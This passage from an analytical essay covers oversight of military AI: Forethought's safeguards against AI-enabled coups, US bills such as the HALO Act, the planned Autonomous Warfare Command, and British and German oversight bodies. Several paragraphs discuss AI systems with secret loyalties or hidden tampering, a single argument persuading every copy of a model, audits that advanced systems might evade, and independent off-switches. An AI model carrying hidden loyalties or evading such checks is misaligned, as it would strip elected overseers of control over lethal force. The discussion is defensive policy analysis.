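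None of this shows that anyone is planning a coup, and an officer's opinion of diversity programmes is weak evidence of whether she would obey an order to ignore an election. The effect on the officers who remain may matter more than who has left. Cohn borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that members of a declining organisation can leave, speak up or go along with it. If speaking up brings punishment, more people will leave or go along. She concludes that the dismissals make a military coup less likely but obedience to questionable orders more likely. She also expects the forces to fight worse, because officers chosen for loyalty don't give their leader bad news. This is partly why Saddam Hussein was unprepared for the fast American advance in 2003.

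### Machines that follow the law

Forethought suggests giving military AI some of human soldiers' willingness to refuse orders. Developers would train it to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, and independent groups would test it in a very wide range of situations before deployment. A well-trained model and all its copies might refuse a plainly illegal order almost every time. But a million copies would be much closer to one soldier who can refuse than to a million, because a plotter who persuades one copy can probably use the same argument to persuade the rest.

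A coup also rarely looks plainly illegal to everyone involved. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the legislature may each claim to be acting legally, and a president with a powerful AI adviser could produce a convincing legal case for almost anything. Forethought admits that it isn't clear what a military AI should do in that situation. Commanders may also resist buying weapons that can refuse orders. They could extend to software the Air Force's likely argument against Hering, that nobody elected the person who refuses.

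Forethought tentatively proposes a narrower rule that seems more promising to test and enforce. Under it, fully autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens at home, and only human soldiers could respond to an uprising. A coup leader would then still depend on people who can refuse orders when he most needs obedience. A ruler could still use machines to watch, jam or surround his opponents, so testers would have to look for such gaps.

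Forethought also wants people to hold a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment. An enemy who captured the switch could disarm a country, so it would need extremely good security. Some of the people holding it would also have to be people the president did not appoint, because a switch held only by appointees would offer little protection against the president.

Rules do nothing about hidden loyalties, so Forethought recommends that independent auditors examine models, training data and the code that produced them. Companies would split development between teams, have several people review all code, and keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model to reveal later tampering. These checks could slow research, and companies may not want outsiders to see so much. The auditors' own AI may also be too weak to find what a more advanced system has hidden.

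### Several suppliers and shared access

Another proposal is to buy military AI from several companies, so that one secret loyalty cannot spread through the whole force. Suppose each of four suppliers independently has a 5% chance of delivering compromised systems. The chance that all four do is about one in 160,000, but the chance that at least one does is 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. The army is then much less likely to lose control of all its robots but more likely to have some that obey the wrong person, and a few battalions can be enough for a coup. The suppliers also may not be independent. Forethought warns that if they all use one company's AI to design their robots, that company could subvert them all.

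Having several suppliers would be a little like having the parallel forces that De Bruin studied. Her results suggest that a coup would be more likely to fail, but perhaps only after one group of machines had fought another. They also give some reason to doubt Forethought's hope that many people would seize power only if it were easy, because parallel forces made coups harder without making attempts less common. That evidence isn't decisive, because creating a rival force gives soldiers a grievance, and buying from a second software company probably would not.

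Forethought would also share advanced AI more widely, so that no small group had a monopoly on it. Strategy tools could usually go to the public, or at least to all political parties. Terrorists might use weapons-design tools if those were public, so several government bodies would oversee their use. Each additional person with access could leak these tools, but Forethought considers giving access to only one person or group the worst option.

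A leader trying to seize power might remove all these safeguards. Forethought replies that some are hard to remove, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. That was reasonable in April 2025, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since shown that a government can turn to suppliers that accept its terms.

The safeguard closest to existing military practice is to spread control of autonomous weapons among many officers. Each would command a small group, so a general who wanted a large force would have to persuade the officers below him. Alternatively, several people would have to approve any order to a large force, and a court might be able to veto it. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be an obvious place to start. Extra approvals would slow the response to a sudden attack, so they suit changes of mission better than split-second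 defence. They also depend on people who judge independently, as two-person control of nuclear weapons does. If 20 colonels share control and each would refuse an illegal order one time in ten, the chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If the secretary has promoted only colonels who would refuse one time in a thousand, the chance is 2%, even though the formal command structure is the same.

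## What legislatures can require, in the United States, Britain and Germany

A legislature can limit by statute how a defence secretary chooses the officers who control autonomous weapons. It can also demand records, withhold money and refuse to confirm appointees. Members of Congress proposed several laws on military AI in 2026, but nearly all of them would regulate the machines and the records, and they barely address the careers of the people who supervise the machines.

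### What the HALO Act asks of people

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, S. 4697) on 8 June 2026. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets.

The bill would require the secretary of defense to make sure that a named commander was accountable for each "engagement or class of engagements", however much the AI had contributed. This commander is defined as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could well be a four-star general. If the head of Central Command had personally judged each of the first 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, he would have had at most about 86 seconds for each. Presumably that is why the bill allows accountability for a whole class, but a general could then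 approve a class without looking at any of the targets in it.

The wording does have one advantage, in that a commander accountable for a class of strikes has to answer for the rules that govern it, including casualty limits like those in Gaza.

The bill also requires records of target selection data, the system's decision logic and what operators did, in enough detail to review later whether the strike complied with the rules. The weapon must show its operators the "quality and sufficiency" of its data, which might have helped at Minab. But the bill doesn't require anyone to read the records routinely, and Congress has no right to see them, only reports written by the secretary's staff.

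The senior review would largely copy the one in Directive 3000.09. The same officials would check a weapon before development and again before fielding. Putting the review in a statute would stop a secretary from abolishing it by memo. The bill leaves out the directive's waiver for urgent military need, and it requires a review of some otherwise exempt defensive weapons if they would fire over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

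The provision most directly about competence is optional. Under the bill, testing "may" include checks on whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the system's recommendations, so the Pentagon could comply fully without measuring either. Changing "may" to "shall" would probably help the analysts who use these systems more than most of the rest of the bill would.

### Exemptions and omissions

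The bill's design rules, senior review and list of prohibited uses don't apply to a system whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets, though its testing requirements do. Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, would seem to qualify for this exemption. Maven might not, because it also ranks the aircraft that could carry out the strike. But a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Maven isn't a weapon system at all, and the bill also exempts systems that aren't weapon systems.

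The text has no provisions on how the department selects overseers, how long they stay or who can dismiss them. A secretary could comply with every section while removing each commander who objected to a target list. The reports to Congress would not reveal this, because they cover systems, incidents and training. Congress could add a few lines requiring the department to report how many review posts were vacant, how long people had held the others, and who had left early and why.

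Schiff requires the secretary to update whistleblower protections so that anyone who develops or uses military AI can report concerns in confidence, and sometimes anonymously. But the secretary decides which updates are appropriate, and confidentiality does not extend to "significant misconduct, including violations of law". The drafters probably meant to stop wrongdoers from using confidentiality to protect themselves, but an analyst with evidence of an unlawful strike might read the exception as a warning that her name could come out. She could instead write to a member of Congress or an inspector general, since existing law already protects service members who do so.

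Twice a year, the secretary would have to report to three committees in each chamber, assessing how effective human oversight had been in significant operations, accounting for incidents that harmed civilians, and listing weapons already in use that did not comply. A one-off review of existing weapons would also be due about a year after the bill became law. The secretary would have to immediately stop using any that failed, but the plan for fixing them would have to include any justification for continuing to use them in the meantime. A department that wanted to keep using a weapon would rely on that provision for a justification.

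The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes two related bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI.

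### The defence act for 2026

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, so members who want a law on military AI usually try to attach it to that act. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, picks out section 1061, which requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, and to say for which weapon, why and for how long.

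These notices are useful but narrow. The committees learn when the department waives the senior review, but not what happened when it held one. Software that produces target lists needs no review and therefore no waiver. If the committees receive no notices for a year, the department may have reviewed every autonomous weapon, or it may have classified them all as semi-autonomous.

Section 1654 is more specific about who makes a decision. It forbids the Pentagon to buy missile interception as a subscription service, and allows only federal employees and members of the armed forces to decide to fire. Congress did not extend the rule to targeting software. Toh points out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army, and argues that this gives the Army less reason to build the knowledge it needs to understand the system's risks. Other sections require the Pentagon to create a framework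 for AI security risks and require intelligence agencies to track their AI's performance, including whether it is safe and lawful. Toh calls the rules for intelligence agencies "threadbare" compared with President Biden's 2024 guidance, which had called for independent reviewers and ways for whistleblowers to report problems.

### The bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee put a much fuller set of rules into its bill for 2027. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law along with the senior review. According to Liang, it also requires that people be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of its target selection data and logic. A repository would collect failures and near misses, and no AI could decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which mostly follows a bill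 by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text also draws on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that was meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

The House's version would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents, so incident reporting may have the best chance of surviving negotiations. But MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House bill would create a framework to approve and deploy AI models faster.

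Neither bill had become law by early December. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill on 14 July, chiefly over the war with Iran. The House passed its version on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212 according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, or by 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a package that would keep the government open after 11 December and might include the defence bill. He was still negotiating that day, and some Democrats wanted to add a ban on funding the war (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*).

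If the package fails, the problem will pass to the next Congress. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and have promised "intense oversight" of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

### A command that tests its own weapons

The Senate bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, led by a four-star general, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. It would be much like the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September, with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggested that the final act might not include the command.

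Hegseth may not need the act to create the command. Vincent reports that a new command requires authorisation by statute, but National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and has 60 days afterwards to notify Congress. The second account seems stronger because it cites the section of law and the example of Space Command, which President Trump re-established in 2019. The special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may still need legislation, which would give Congress more control over those powers than over the creation of the command.

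Each armed service already runs operational tests, so it would not be unusual for this command to have its own testers. But the command would exist to get autonomous weapons into use, its budget and reputation would grow with the number it fielded, and organisations that want a weapon tend to judge it leniently. The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's separate operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but Liang notes that the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, on top of the staff it lost in 2025.

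Owen West and Max Strasiser, who are preparing the command, see its closeness to the front as a strength. They wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems grow and which the Pentagon cuts, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They have a point, because a drone that works on a test range may fail against an enemy who jams it, and soldiers in combat will find that out quickly.

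They will be much slower to find out about wrong targets. If a fraction *e* of strikes hit the wrong thing, and the forces discover a fraction *d* of those mistakes, the error rate on record is

$$e_{\text{recorded}} = e \times d$$

Suppose a system makes 200 strikes, 20 of them wrong, and the military discovers one mistake in five. The record shows four errors, or 2%, when the real rate is 10%. Jams and crashes are not undercounted in this way, because operators see them happen. Testing in combat will therefore tend to favour weapons that reliably hit a target, even if it is sometimes the wrong one. An independent tester could correct for this bias by checking a random sample of strikes, but only if the command hands over the data.

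### What Senate confirmation adds

The command's first permanent leader will need the Senate's consent. At the confirmation hearing, senators can ask the nominee who will test the weapons, what happens to a tester who reports a failure, and how long operators will stay with one system. The Armed Services Committee also customarily asks senior officers to promise to give their personal views when asked, even if those views differ from the administration's.

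The timing may help, because a Senate led by Democrats would probably hold the hearing. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice by 7 January, after the new Congress convenes.

Confirmation is a reasonable test of competence, but it barely protects an officer's independence, because senators confirm an officer once and the president can remove that officer at any time afterwards. Any hearing may also come after some of the most important decisions about who will supervise these weapons and what careers those supervisors can expect. West and Strasiser, who needed no confirmation and report directly to Hegseth, were scheduled to give the services directions on robotics career fields by 4 December.

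### What reaches the committees

Members of Congress can read classified documents, but they can't discuss them in public, and relatively few of their aides have the clearances to help. The public can't read even the Pentagon's unclassified targeting manual. The HALO Act would require the Pentagon to publish changes to its ethical principles for AI and its responsible AI strategy 30 days before they took effect. If that rule also covered Directive 3000.09, voters would know whether the update due in September exists.

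For most other matters, Congress relies on reports it has ordered. The number of required Pentagon reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael said in June that AI could draft an annual report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said that a short-staffed team had used the department's AI platform to write a report for Congress, and that the team itself had called it the best they had written in five years.

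If all 1,400 reports took as long as Michael's example, they would occupy about 140 people full time, compared with three or four if AI drafted them. Some of that work is surely waste, and a faster report might at least arrive by its deadline. But an official who spends 200 hours on a report also reads the files and telephones people about gaps in them. An AI model that drafts only from the papers an official uploads cannot detect that a command never sent its incident log. The official who signs the draft, like an analyst given a list of targets, may then approve it without checking whether anything is missing.

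The HALO Act would require five reports a year. At Michael's rate, the department could draft all five in 25 hours. A committee could also require the underlying data and the name of an official who had checked the facts and would testify about them.

Committees can also punish delay. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that the Senate's bill contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The penalty is small, but it falls on the officials who are late, as Feaver's model recommends.

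### Britain's responsible AI officers

Britain's defence ministry requires each part of its organisation to have a named person whose job is the responsible use of AI, which the American bills do not. This requirement is in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an internal rule book published in November 2024. The rule book covers AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice, so it covers a targeting list, which Directive 3000.09 does not.

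The ministry's main organisations, such as the Army and the Royal Navy, each appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer from within to oversee how the organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. These officers can learn about a system while engineers can still change it, and may know which projects are in trouble long before any politician does. But the organisation that wants the system also chooses the officer, and superiors in the same ministry control the officer's next job. Parliament has no vote on the appointment. The rule requiring these officers is not a statute, so a future defence secretary could drop it without asking Parliament.

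Two parliamentary committees have examined the ministry's work on AI. One, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. It found that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible", and said that Parliament needed more information to hold ministers to account. It also wanted an official definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined to adopt one, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Britain has such weapons.

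In a January 2025 report, the House of Commons Defence Committee was more worried about Britain falling behind. It saw a gap between what the ministry said about AI and what it did, with too few skilled people and poor digital infrastructure. A shortage of people who understand the technology makes it harder for the ministry to control AI, the Lords' main concern, as well as to use it, which was the main concern in the Commons.

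British MPs have no legal right to approve military operations. Governments have often sought a vote since the Iraq war of 2003, but Theresa May's government bombed targets in Syria in 2018 without one.

### Germany's armed forces commissioner

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, provides for a parliamentary commissioner who protects soldiers' basic rights and helps the parliament, the Bundestag, control the military. Members of the Bundestag elect the commissioner by secret ballot for five years, and only they can vote to remove the commissioner early. Henning Otte, a former member of parliament from the Christian Democratic Union, has held the post since 2025.

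Any soldier may write to the commissioner without going through superiors, and the law forbids punishing or disadvantaging a soldier for doing so. The commissioner does not act on anonymous letters but can keep a writer's name confidential. The commissioner may visit any unit without notice and demand files from the ministry. The defence minister or the minister's deputy can refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy, and must defend the refusal before the Bundestag's defence committee. An American analyst can also write to a legislator, but that legislator has no comparable right to visit her unit without notice and demand records.

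The commissioner can investigate, recommend and report, but can't give orders. About 60 staff cover more than 180,000 soldiers, and most of their cases concern ordinary matters such as housing, equipment, promotion and bullying. Nothing suggests the office has the engineers it would need to judge a targeting model.

The Bundestag must also approve armed deployments abroad in advance, except in emergencies. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must state the mission, the area, the forces' capabilities, the maximum number of soldiers, the duration and the cost. Members can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and they can later withdraw their consent. In principle, they could refuse a mission whose capabilities included a targeting system they distrusted. But as software replaces staff, members can judge less about a mission's scale from the limit on soldiers. If 20 people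 can do the targeting work of 2,000, a mandate for a few hundred soldiers could cover a very large bombing campaign.

### Refusing an order in Germany

German soldiers must obey lawful orders, but the Soldiers Act lets them refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and requires them to refuse one that would involve committing a crime. Refusing is risky, because a soldier who wrongly thinks an order violates human dignity escapes responsibility only if the mistake was unavoidable and the soldier could not reasonably have been expected to make an ordinary complaint first.

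In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on a software project for the German armed forces because he feared it would support the war in Iraq, which he thought illegal. A military court demoted him. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him, ruling that freedom of conscience protected his refusal, whereas Major Hering had lost his career for asking a question.

Pfaff's case would help an engineer or analyst who objected to a whole programme on grounds of conscience. It would help her much less if she thought the software had mistaken a grain truck for a launcher, because she would be disputing a fact rather than following her conscience, and courts would probably leave that to her commander. She could still write to the commissioner if she were ordered to approve targets without examining them.

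### An overseer chosen by the ministry or by parliament

| Post | Who chooses | Who can remove | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Responsible AI Senior Officer | The officer's own organisation | The ministry | The ministry |
| Commander of the planned US Autonomous Warfare Command | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president | The secretary of defense, and Congress when it asks |
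| German armed forces commissioner | The Bundestag | The Bundestag | The Bundestag |

A British AI officer probably knows far more about a given system than the German commissioner does and can intervene earlier, so the officer is more likely to notice that a model performs badly in winter light. The commissioner is more useful if a minister wants the winter tests kept quiet, because the commissioner can criticise the minister to elected representatives without the minister's permission.

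Party politics still affects the choice of commissioner when parliament elects one, because the majority that elects the commissioner normally also supports the government. In 2020 the Social Democrats, then in the governing coalition, declined to renominate the sitting commissioner, Hans-Peter Bartels, although he wanted to continue and had support in other parties. They chose Eva Högl, one of their members of parliament, instead. Bartels could finish his term, but a commissioner who hopes for a second term has some reason not to offend the governing parties. A single longer term would reduce that pressure.

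Britain has moved partly towards the German arrangement. The Armed Forces Commissioner Act 2025 creates a commissioner whom service personnel can contact directly and whose reports go before Parliament. The King appoints the commissioner on the defence secretary's recommendation, so the minister still makes the choice. The commissioner deals with general welfare in the forces, so an analyst could complain about exhausting shifts but perhaps not about faulty target lists.

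The closest American equivalent is GAO. Its head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. GAO has technical staff, and much of what the public knows about the Pentagon's AI reviewers comes from its audits. But it mostly audits programmes over many months and is not set up to take soldiers' reports about recent strikes. A legislature could get more from an outside auditor or commissioner by giving an AI officer inside the ministry a legal right to send them findings directly.

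### What the public supports

Legislators have more reason to do any of this if voters care. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and China. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from studying satellite images of supply routes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

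The fully autonomous system, which can kill on its own, got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is 4, though the paper gives it as 3.5. The other five uses were rated higher in every country. They included using AI to identify targets for future air strikes, which respondents were fairly comfortable with.

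The best predictor of support was whether someone thought AI was good for society. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of belief in AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support for its military uses, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were no less supportive of the six uses as a whole, although they rated the fully autonomous system lower. People who worried about AI's risks supported its military use slightly more, though Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. Some of them may think their country needs military AI because it is dangerous and rivals will have it, but the survey can't show whether that is the reason.

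Opinion may have changed since the survey, which ended before the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab. The survey described a defensive system, and respondents might have rated a machine that hunts people lower. The questions did not cover who the human overseers should be, how much time they should have or who should be able to dismiss them, so someone who approved of AI suggesting attack options in combat may have been imagining a careful officer with time to think.

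The weapons that worry the public most already require senior review. A legislator who wants to protect the people who check target lists can't count on much pressure from voters, at least until voters learn how the checking works.
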